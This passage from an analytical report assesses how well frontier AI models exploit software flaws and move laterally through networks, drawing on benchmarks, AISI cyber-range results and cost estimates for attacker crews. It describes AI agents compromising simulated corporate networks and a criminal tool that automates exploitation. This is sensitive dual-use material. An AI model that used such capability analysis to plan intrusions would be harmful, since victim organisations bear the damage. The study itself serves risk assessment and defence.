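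Astra's 39% on the new set is more credible evidence of skill than its 100% on the older one, but the drop doesn't measure how much it had memorised. Experts knew or strongly suspected that the 41 older flaws would allow an attacker to run code, while OpenAI warns that some of the 20 newer ones may not. The newer test also gives no credit for anything short of full code execution. The comparison with Sol is more useful. Astra succeeded about seven times as often as Sol when a limit on the number of turns held Sol to 5.5%, but only a little over three times as often when Sol had fewer limits and reached 11.5%. Even the lower ratio is rough, because the test covers only 20 flaws, all in one engine.

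Astra's 42.4% score on ExploitGym probably understates its ability. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only about 60 to 70% of the flaws can be exploited in the default setting, where the standard defences are off. If OpenAI used that setting, Astra exploited roughly two-thirds of the exploitable flaws. Astra had no time limit, but OpenAI thinks this made little difference.

Astra also showed some ability to find new flaws and chain them. During the test on the 20 newer flaws, it discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit. In separate expert-led tests, it built a chain of previously unknown flaws that took over a hardened browser, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's rights into full control. OpenAI's announcement names neither product.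 It also doesn't give the number of attempts or the amount of help from the experts, so it is unclear how often Astra would succeed.

An outside assessment found less dramatic results. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, set Astra goals on current software and devices in which nobody had planted a flaw. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, says that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges but none in the hardest category, while Sol solved 34. Astra found a zero-day in the latest version of a widely used database system and used it to run code on the server. It also broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape it.

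Irregular concludes that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of the browser and the operating system. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's experts may have chosen more promising targets or given the model more time. Astra can probably defeat some well-protected systems, but there is no good public estimate of how many.

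### Anthropic's findings on Mythos

Anthropic had made a similar claim in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview and said the model was much better than earlier ones at both finding and exploiting flaws. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview could often write exploits that ran arbitrary code, even with very little information about the flaw, while earlier models rarely could. Anthropic gave the model to companies that wanted to secure their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it generally.

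Epoch AI compared this claim with the public evidence and found it well supported for writing exploits. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (range: 3 to 13 months). Anthropic describes its successor, Mythos 5, as only modestly better. In OpenAI's launch table, the most recent Mythos model scores 30.4% on ExploitGym, about the same as Sol and well below Astra.

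The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

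Epoch AI suspects that the model's main advantage in searching for flaws is judging which findings matter. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, which saves experts a lot of checking. The security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also reported that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious exploit. A company that patches only the flaws rated severe may therefore be less safe than it thinks.

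### How quickly attacks follow patches

When a software maker releases a patch, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack companies that haven't installed the update. The models in ExploitBench worked from the same information. GTIG has found at least one criminal system, exploit_agent, that did the comparison, wrote the exploits and launched them without a person. The PaperCut campaign began four days after the flaws became public, long before the typical organisation in Verizon's data would have finished patching.

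Attackers used nearly a third of exploited vulnerabilities on or before the day they were disclosed, according to *Zero-day exploits hit enterprises faster and harder*, a summary by the news aggregator daily.dev. The summary doesn't explain how the figure was calculated, so it is best treated as a rough indication.

GTIG counted 100 zero-days in use by attackers in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025*. The monthly average has risen from about eight in 2025 to 11 in 2026, with 22 in August. GTIG also found that disclosures of flaws and exploits for them both nearly doubled between January and August.

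These numbers don't establish that AI caused the rise. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the seven months before August averaged between nine and ten zero-days, barely more than in 2025. August may be the start of a trend or an exceptional month. Defenders who search harder will also notice more attacks. Human professionals were already supplying many zero-days before AI could. Cybersecurity Dive reported that surveillance software companies were behind 15 of the 42 zero-days that GTIG could attribute in 2025.

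Known flaws and exploits both roughly doubled, so the number of exploits per disclosed flaw hardly changed. The rise may also have come from defenders using AI tools to report more flaws, which would have given attackers more to work with. AI would then have contributed to the rise even if no attacker had used it.

Direct evidence of attackers using AI covers only a small number of cases. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that AI had helped attackers study targets, deceive people and write malware. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. Google's researchers also saw a North Korean group send thousands of prompts to analyse flaws and check exploits. GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told SiliconANGLE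 (2026) that there are probably many more AI-made zero-days than his team can trace. He may well be right, but nobody can yet say what share of the 2026 increase comes from attackers' use of AI. That share seems likely to be larger for known vulnerabilities, where a model has a patch to work from, than for zero-days.

### Whether defenders can get there first

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before anyone attacks. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* gives two reasons to think defenders have an advantage. They can let an AI agent read their own source code, and they can use the newest models while attackers depend on weaker ones that anyone can download. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman urges organisations to improve their security while this head start lasts.

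The argument is strongest for companies that make software. Palo Alto Networks estimated that AI models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. The curl result is also encouraging, if it means that thorough searching eventually leaves little to find. But the freight company mostly runs software that other firms wrote. It often can't read the code, and it depends on the maker to find flaws and release patches. The advantage of better models isn't secure either, because criminals sell stolen access to the newest ones, and exploit_agent was connected to several of them.

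When software makers find flaws faster, companies also have more patches to install, and attackers can study each patch for clues to the flaw it fixes. OpenAI acknowledges that vulnerability reports protect nobody until someone has tested a fix and helped users deploy it. If AI doubles the number of patches and the freight company's administrators install them no faster, the company may become more exposed.

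A company can prevent exploitation of a flaw by installing a patch, if one exists, before a working exploit reaches its systems. Suppose a flaw in the freight company's print server becomes public and attacks begin four days later, as with PaperCut. If the company takes 43 days to install the patch, the median in Verizon's data, the server is exposed for 39 days. Patching within three weeks still leaves it exposed for 17 days, which is ample time for a campaign that attacks hundreds of organisations. Patching within three days fixes the flaw before the attacks begin. As exploits arrive sooner, moderate improvements in patching speed lose much of their value, and the company is protected only if it patches very quickly or takes the server off the internet until it is patched.

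Faster patching doesn't help against a zero-day, because no patch exists yet, or against an intruder who got in before the patch and has since created another way in. In those cases the freight company's losses depend on what the print server can reach and how soon somebody notices it connecting to machines it has no reason to contact.

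## What lateral movement adds

An intruder who controls the freight company's print server still has to find the customer database. The server's settings may show a few neighbouring machines, but not which server holds the database, which accounts can open it or which connections the company blocks. The intruder has to learn these things by exploring, and each discovery changes what to try next. Moving through a network therefore takes planning and persistence as well as technical skill.

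### Why a network is harder than a set of puzzles

Researchers often test AI agents on capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained security puzzles that an agent solves by retrieving a hidden string. An agent solving such a puzzle has three advantages over an intruder in a company network: the puzzle's author has made sure that a solution exists, the agent is given everything relevant, and the job is done once it has the string.

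An agent on the print server has to map an unfamiliar network. It can see only the machines that the print server can reach, and that view changes when employees log off or administrators change a password. The agent also has to keep track of which accounts it controls, where each one works and what it has already tried. A long attack produces far more text than a language model can consider at once, so the agent has to rely on its own notes. If it wrongly records that an account has administrator's rights, it may spend hours on a plan that can't work.

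Suppose the print server can reach forty machines, and only two of them lead towards the database. The agent has to choose which machines to pursue and abandon a route when the evidence suggests it won't work. This is hard because a mistyped command, a blocked connection and a hopeless route can look much the same to the agent. The steps also depend on one another. A password from the first machine may be useful only on the third, and a mistake on the first may not show until then.

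The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out that even expert-level puzzles test skills in isolation. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the model solved 73% of these puzzles but took over a simulated company network in only 3 of 10 attempts. The two success rates measure different things, so the gap between them has no exact meaning, but they show that a model can solve most of the puzzles and still fail to take over the network in most attempts.

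A model that fails at browser exploits can still take over a simulated network. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI that anyone can download and run. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model failed to run its own code on any of the 41 browser-engine flaws in ExploitBench, while the most capable models succeeded on 20 of them on average. Yet Kimi K3 took over the same simulated network in one of ten attempts. The designers had planted a path of weaknesses in the network, so the model did not need to write a browser exploit.

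Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar split. Kimi K3 kept track of its attack across several systems and recovered from repeated setbacks. An earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, often completed reconnaissance or a first exploit but solved none of the challenges in the same suite. On Irregular's harder tests of vulnerability research, however, Kimi K3 had no verified successes either. Its advantage over GLM-5.2 seems to be largely its ability to sustain a long attack.

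### Experiments in small networks

Many companies manage their accounts with Active Directory, Microsoft's version of the central directory that the freight company has. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2026) tested an AI agent on a public test network of five Windows machines running Active Directory. The agent started from an attacker's computer already connected to the network, which security testers call an assumed breach. One part of the agent planned the attack and another ran the commands. Happe and Cito tried five combinations of models, running each six times for up to two hours per run. They counted the user accounts that the agent fully compromised and noted promising leads that it hadn't finished pursuing.

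With OpenAI's o1 as the planner and GPT-4o carrying out the commands, runs on the same network took 25 to 66 planning rounds and cost about $9 to $36, with an average of $23. Counting compromised accounts captures partial progress but doesn't distinguish a clerk's account from an administrator's. The publication date can also mislead, because both models date from 2024.

Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Adversary*, tested newer models in a segmented Windows network with working endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. In the simpler of two scenarios, the agent already controlled a workstation where an administrator was logged in, and it had to read a protected file on another machine. In the harder one, it had administrator's rights on a server used to reach other machines and needed several moves to reach the file. The agent issued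 its own commands and had to correct its own errors. Each call to the model was limited to 45,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and whole runs used from under 20,000 tokens to more than a million.

The experiment tested agents at three levels of independence. At the lowest, a human expert gave the agent an ordered list of tasks. At the middle level, the agent wrote its own list. In fully autonomous runs, the agent received only the goal and facts about its foothold, and had to map the network itself before acting. The table shows the highest number of tasks any model completed.

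| Who planned the attack | Simpler scenario | Harder scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 9 of 9 (three of five models) | 6 of 10 |
| Agent, with its own task list | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Agent, fully autonomous | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

With the expert's plan, three models finished the simpler scenario in 17 to 33 minutes. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, completed only 2 of 10 tasks when it worked fully autonomously. The models could evidently carry out the individual steps when the expert had chosen the route and the order. No model completed the harder scenario, even with the expert's plan.

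The scores in the lower two rows are hard to compare with those in the first because the agents decided how many tasks to set themselves. An agent that divides easy work into many small tasks gets a higher percentage. The scores also come from the best of several runs, so a typical run did worse. A copy of the same model judged whether each task had succeeded, and Mamun and colleagues checked its judgments by hand only for the runs with an expert's plan.

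Two runs in the simpler scenario show that a task count may be a poor measure of an attack's success. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working fully autonomously, completed 16 of its 20 tasks but never reached the file. Claude Opus 4.5, following its own task list, completed 19 of 20 and read the file. It failed to obtain the administrator's credentials, which the expert's plan treated as essential, but found another way to the file.

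Most of the failures Mamun and colleagues describe would be familiar to system administrators. Commands failed because of their formatting, software didn't install properly, and agents mishandled credentials or lost track of which ones they had. One early task took nine attempts and 11 minutes. Some agents also repeated a failing approach with only superficial changes. In its fully autonomous run, Sonnet 4.5 failed a single credential task 15 times, using about 260,000 tokens.

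Another way to deal with faulty commands is to have separate software write them. Singer and colleagues (2025) used Incalmo, a software layer that turns an agent's broad intentions into working commands, and tested it on MHBench, a set of networks with several machines each. Mamun and colleagues object that such a layer hides one of the main reasons agents fail in practice. That objection matters more for judging what the model can do unaided than for judging danger. A criminal can write the same kind of software, so a test that includes it is closer to what a well-prepared attacker could get from the model.

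*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for safely testing attackers or defenders. It used eight MHBench scenarios with 2 to 30 machines, commercial training networks, and two simulations of about 15 and 20 machines. The attackers had success rates of 41% to 100% when nobody defended the networks and 0% to 55% against AI defenders. Every successful move between machines used valid credentials, which fits the earlier evidence on careless administration.

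*AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested six leading AI systems in several simulated networks and found weaker attack performance than the other studies. The systems could get footholds and compromise some internal machines, but their results varied between repeated runs. They often missed parts of the network and failed when they had to complete a chain of steps after entry. Different networks, budgets and definitions of success probably explain much of the disagreement between these studies. A single series of tests on one network shows more clearly how the models have changed.

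### The Last Ones

AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four segments. It tests a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network. The agent starts with access to the network, follows a path the designers planted, and faces no defenders. It can use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview. AISI's joint assessment with CAISI covers more recent models.

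| Model | Average step reached | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | no figure given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | no figure given | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | none reported |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

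Ten attempts are too few for precise rates. Three completions in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. The later version of Mythos Preview may therefore be much better than the first on this network, or only slightly better. But the later version also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had completed before. The first version got stuck in the office computers that come before the industrial equipment.

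The token limit also affects the results. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a chart on which older models such as GPT-4o stop making progress early, while the newest ones climb steeply after the first million tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and expects it to get further with more. Attackers who can afford longer runs could therefore exceed these completion rates.

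Such runs are inexpensive. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one full-length attempt at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and DeepSeek got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the best models of its time.

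With a 10% chance per attempt, Kimi K3 would have a 65% chance of at least one takeover in ten independent attempts. But researchers can restore a simulated network before every attempt. Happe and Cito recommend doing so because their agent's actions damage the network. The freight company's network would keep the effects of each failure, including locked accounts and crashed services, and the company might change its passwords between attempts. An attacker could avoid these problems by attacking ten similar companies once each.

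AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. In its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it refers more loosely to tasks that take professionals days. The two descriptions are consistent if they refer to working time, since 20 hours is two and a half eight-hour days. But the actual time could vary a lot between experts. One who specialises in Windows networks and recognises the planted weaknesses might finish sooner, while one who follows several wrong routes could take much longer. A 30% completion rate also doesn't mean that a model can replace 20 hours of expert work, because someone has to deal with the seven in ten attempts that fail.

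### How errors add up over 32 steps

A long attack seems to require very high reliability at each step. Suppose an agent has the same independent chance, *p*, of succeeding at each step and must stop at its first failure. Its chance of completing all 32 steps is *p*³², so a completion rate of 30% requires *p* = 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3%. The last column below gives the average number of steps such an agent would complete.

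| Success at each step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 93.1% | 10% | 12 |
| 96.3% | 30% | 18 |
| 98.4% | 60% | 25 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

In this model, an agent that succeeds at 90% of steps almost never takes over the network, while one that succeeds at 99% usually does. Tests of single steps could therefore show steady, modest progress while the completion rate for the whole attack rose from nearly zero to more than half.

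Real agents don't fit the model well, however. Mythos Preview completed the network in 30% of its first ten attempts. For that completion rate, the model predicts an average of 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. For Kimi K3's 10%, it predicts 12, but Kimi K3 averaged 17. The best American models also got further than predicted from their completion rates. The comparison is rough because there were so few attempts, but the most likely explanation is that the steps are not equally hard, so agents get through most of the early ones and then fail at a few difficult points.

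Retries also violate the assumptions. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tries has about one chance in 90,000 of completing 32 steps if it gets only one try at each. With three tries per step, its success rate per step rises to 97.3% and its chance of completing all 32 steps rises to 42%. First-try reliability is therefore a poor predictor of whether an agent that notices its mistakes will complete a long attack.

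The calculation for three tries assumes that the tries are independent, which is often false. When Sonnet 4.5 tried the same credential task 15 times, it mostly repeated its earlier mistakes in the later tries. An agent benefits from retries only if it works out why it failed, or at least tries something different. In a defended network, each failure also gives the security staff another chance to notice the intruder.

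Alternative routes can help even when retries don't. If two unrelated routes lead to the database and each works 60% of the time, the agent has an 84% chance of getting there. The Opus 4.5 run that reached the file without the administrator's credentials used an alternative route. A large company with thousands of accounts and years of neglected settings may offer many more routes than a range of 20 machines. It also has many more dead ends, so we can't assume its size favours the attacker.

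### Why the average step can mislead

The average number of steps an agent completes may not show whether it ever finishes. An agent that always gets stuck after 22 of the 32 steps has the same average as one that completes all 32 in half its attempts and gets stuck after 12 in the rest, but only the second ever takes over the network. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts. It completed all 32 in three of them, and the other seven ended, on average, at about step 18.

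The steps also differ in difficulty and importance. Going from step 1 to step 7 may take an agent less skill than going from step 11 to step 12. AISI found that GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI cautions that a stall doesn't reveal what was missing. The model may have lacked a particular technical skill or been unable to sustain a long plan. An average would not show an improvement that gets a model past such a point only rarely, although an attacker may need only one success.

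Step counts also measure progress along the designers' path, so an agent that finds a shortcut can score badly while doing more damage than one that follows the path. The completion rate avoids this problem but can't distinguish between two agents that never finish. Reporting both is more informative than reporting either alone, especially with a description of where the failed attempts ended.

### The cyber time horizon

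AISI measures the general trend with a cyber time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, here 80%. A task's length is AISI's figure for how long an expert would need. The tasks are narrow, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in one system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes when it could use 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which means it almost triples in a year. In February 2026, AISI put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year. Leaving out any one model keeps this second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from data on software tasks by METR, a research non-profit. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either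 trend predicted.

The trend has become harder to measure because few of the test's tasks are still difficult for models. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Once models succeed at nearly every task, the test can't show whether their horizon is 15 hours or 50. AISI also timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

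Each of these tasks takes place in a self-contained setup with little or no lateral movement, so the horizon only indirectly measures the ability to spread through a network. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier on the narrow tasks, but like one released almost seven months earlier on the range The Last Ones. AISI has fewer ranges than tasks, so it considers the range comparison weaker. If the difference is real, some models learn the individual skills before they can combine them.

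No model in the results above completed The Last Ones, the 20-hour network, 80% of the time, so none had shown a 20-hour time horizon there by AISI's usual standard. The best models had met a 50% standard by July 2026, though the network has a planted path.

### Zero Energy

AISI removed the planted path from its next range, a simulated research company with much stronger security than The Last Ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the company, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before them, failed in every attempt. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth.

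According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI's test network had separate account directories for the company's offices, network management and research. Administrators used a dedicated workstation, and the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic. The agents began on a computer connected to the network but had no login. AISI gave them only a goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems. The agents formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges.

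| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are much stronger evidence of reliability than three in ten. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, the chance of twelve straight successes would be less than 5%. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). AISI had spent five months on the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to remain unbeaten for much longer.

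Sol had no successes on the network and GPT-6 Astra had eleven out of eleven, even though Sol was not far behind on some tests of exploitation, including ExploitGym. Errors add up over a long attack, which could explain how a moderate advantage at each step led to such a large gap. Sol may instead have lacked one ability that the network required, such as devising a new technique when the known ones failed. The success rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

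Even the median time of 42.6 hours is short compared with the 14 days that intruders typically went undetected in Mandiant's data. But those intruders were mostly humans attacking real companies, and many were presumably trying to stay hidden. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security staff to investigate alerts, so the agents could experiment freely.

Other features of the range also made the agents' work easier. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they didn't run well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users, no forgotten old systems, and no cloud service to manage logins, which most organisations now have. Not all of these differences helped the agents, since forgotten systems would have given them more to exploit. A cloud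 service, however, would have been another part of the network for them to deal with.

The most important flaw was a mistake in the router's settings. AISI had intended the agents to break into outward-facing machines before they could reach the protected ones inside. The mistake let them contact the internal systems directly, although they still had no login. Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence about getting into a company. It is better evidence about what happens once an intruder can reach the internal network, which was harder to measure before.

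Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's security design, warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also thinks many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. If the freight company has accounts with too many rights and patches its servers after 43 days, the agents might find an easier route than the one they had to invent in Zero Energy.

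AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between the range's networks and to start future tests from two positions, one outside the company and one inside. Comparing the results would show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in and how much in spreading afterwards.

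## Why the combination changes the risk

An attacker who already has more footholds than anyone can follow up gains little from another way in. This is the main reason to think that an AI system limited to spear-phishing adds less risk than one that can exploit flaws and move through networks. The argument has four premises:

1. Serious harm to a large company usually requires several stages.
2. The supply of skilled labour after entry limits how many footholds attackers can use.
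3. Automating phishing leaves that limit in place.
4. Automating exploitation and lateral movement removes it.

If all four are true, automating the later skills adds more risk than automating phishing.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a criminal group gains *F* footholds in a year, each at a different company. (Several accounts at the freight company count as one, because the group can take over that network only once.) Its human crew has time to work on *C* of them and takes over the network in a share *h* of those cases. An AI agent works on whatever is left and succeeds in a share *a*. Then:

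completed intrusions = *h* × min(*F*, *C*) + *a* × max(*F* − *C*, 0)

The crew can't work on more footholds than the group has (*F*) or than the crew has time for (*C*), so its successes depend on the smaller of the two. The agent has footholds to work on only if *F* is larger than *C*. All the numbers in the table below are invented, including the success rates of 30% for the crew and 10% for the agent.

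| | Crew has time for 20 | Crew has time for 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 footholds, no agent | 6 | 15 |
| 150 footholds, no agent | 6 | 45 |
| 50 footholds, with agent | 9 | 15 |
| 150 footholds, with agent | 19 | 45 |

The small crew leaves 30 of its 50 footholds unused, so tripling the footholds through better phishing adds no intrusions. An agent that works on those 30 adds three intrusions. Better phishing and the agent together add 13, ten more than the sum of their separate effects. The two skills are complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable.

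With the large crew, the ranking reverses. The crew has time for every foothold, so tripling the number of footholds adds 30 intrusions and the agent adds none. The ranking switches where *C* equals *F*. With 50 footholds, only the agent helps a crew that has time for fewer than 50, and only phishing helps a crew that has time for more than 50.

The formula applies when the crew is better than the agent and so works first. If the agent succeeded 40% of the time, the group would give it every foothold and get 20 intrusions from 50 footholds or 60 from 150. The number of footholds would then be the only limit on intrusions. This ranking of the two skills therefore applies to attackers who don't yet have a capable agent. Once they have one, better phishing helps them more.

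### When one stage is enough

Premise 1 is true for most attempts to take over a whole network, for the same reasons that the intruder with the clerk's account was stopped. It is false for payment fraud, theft from a cloud service that an employee can open directly, and attacks in which an administrator gives away a usable login. The 2025 Oracle campaign was a different kind of exception, because one flaw gave the attackers direct access to the documents.

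In all these cases the foothold is close to the objective, so follow-up takes little labour and a small crew can handle many victims. The harm from phishing then grows roughly in proportion to the number of people it deceives. It is uncertain how common such cases are. Mandiant and Verizon publish the shares of incidents by entry method and by outcome, but these figures don't show how many intruders had to move through a network in between.

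### What each stage costs

The best available test of premise 2 is a cost estimate by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They chose thirteen very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, the WannaCry worm and the data breach at the credit agency Equifax. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would cost a colleague of median skill to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers converted days of work into money at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

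| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Weaponization | 35.9% | 9 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 |

The paper labels the counts in the last column only as "n", but this is the most plausible reading. The shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be averages over all thirteen attacks.

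The table at first appears to contradict premise 2. Lateral movement has no row of its own and falls mostly under "actions on objectives", which accounted for less than a fifth of the cost. That share falls to 11% without one outlier, the 2020 espionage campaign that spread through updates to SolarWinds software. Reconnaissance and weaponization, which both come before entry, accounted for more than half of the cost.

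However, the experts estimated the cost of single attacks, whereas premise 2 is about attackers with many footholds. A group can use the same malicious program against many companies, but it has to explore each network separately. Weaponization cost about $207,000 on average, and actions on objectives cost about $16,500, excluding SolarWinds. At those rates, a group that reused one program would have spent more on actions on objectives than on weaponization by its thirteenth victim. The comparison is rough, because the averages mix very different attacks, and WannaCry needed no human labour per victim. But it suggests that work after entry becomes the larger expense when attackers reuse a program against many companies.

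The sample also over-represents attacks that need a lot of preparation, such as sabotaging a nuclear plant, which takes a purpose-built weapon. In the four large data breaches, which most resemble an attack on the freight company, bottlenecks were spread more evenly over the stages. Measuring effort in working days also can't account for a skill that the attacker lacks altogether, because a criminal who knows nothing about Windows networks can't make up for it by working longer.

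The same figures also support the argument's conclusion in another way. Reconnaissance and delivery account for 27.5% of the cost of an attack. If AI made both free, which is about the most that automated phishing could do, an attacker with a fixed budget could carry out about 1.4 times as many attacks. If AI made all the other stages free instead, the same budget would pay for about 3.6 times as many. This division of the stages is crude, because some reconnaissance is technical and a phisher has to prepare a malicious file or website, which counts as weaponization. Still, the larger savings are in the technical work, much of which takes place before the attacker enters the network.

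Some indirect evidence suggests that footholds are plentiful. Many organisations in Verizon's data had accounts with leaked passwords, and most of them presumably didn't lose their whole network as a result. But multi-factor authentication may explain why many of these passwords went unused, so they don't prove that attackers are short of labour. Premise 2 is plausible for criminals who attack many companies, although nobody seems to have counted the usable footholds that attackers abandon for lack of time.

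### What cheap phishing does for a busy crew

Phishing can help a crew with no spare time in two ways, even though premise 3 looks true by definition because a system that writes emails can't escalate privileges.

Phishing can also give the crew better footholds to choose from. Suppose that five of its 50 footholds are administrators' accounts, which lead to a takeover 75% of the time, while the other 45 do so 25% of the time. The overall rate is still 30%, so a crew that picks 20 at random still completes six intrusions on average. If it can recognise the administrators' accounts and starts with them, it completes 7.5. With 150 footholds, 15 of them administrators' accounts, the same crew completes 12.5. The extra phishing has added five intrusions, even though the crew works on no more companies than before. The effect depends on how easily the crew can sort its footholds, and an AI system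 could probably help with that too.

Automation also saves the crew the time it used to spend on phishing. If reconnaissance and delivery took 27.5% of its working hours, as in the cost estimates, a crew that used to handle 20 footholds could handle about 28. It would complete about eight intrusions instead of six, almost as many as the nine it would complete with the agent. This works only if the people who wrote the emails can also break into networks. If one member phishes and another does the technical work, automation gives the technical member no extra time.

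Premise 3 is therefore too strong. Phishing that takes little effort can loosen the limit on labour, though it doesn't remove it. The agent's advantage in the first calculation also comes partly from assuming that all footholds are alike.

### What would remove the limit

The fourth premise combines two skills that affect the calculation differently. A system that can exploit internet-facing servers but do nothing afterwards raises *F*, as phishing does, and is limited by the same shortage of people. It removes the shortage only if it can also work inside the network. The important distinction is between getting into a network and using that access, and exploitation is part of both. An agent that can do both doesn't need phishing, although phishing gives it another way into companies that patch quickly.

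"Removes" is also too strong if the agent often fails. In the example it fails at 27 of the 30 footholds it takes on, and each failure may alert a company or teach defenders to recognise the group's methods. Low reliability matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which company is the victim. If each attempt cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardened range, ten attempts for each success would cost about $1,700. Real networks have staff who respond to alerts, so neither the cost nor the success rate applies to them directly.

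Once an agent can complete intrusions, another stage of the attack may become the limit. An extortion group still has to decide what the stolen data is worth, negotiate with the victim and collect the money without getting caught. If the group in the example can manage only ten extortion cases a year, the 19 intrusions it completes with phishing and the agent give it only ten chances of a ransom. The group may automate the negotiations as well, or pick the ten richest victims. A group that only wants to destroy data has no such limit, so the fourth premise is closest to true for that kind of attacker.

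### Putting probabilities on the stages

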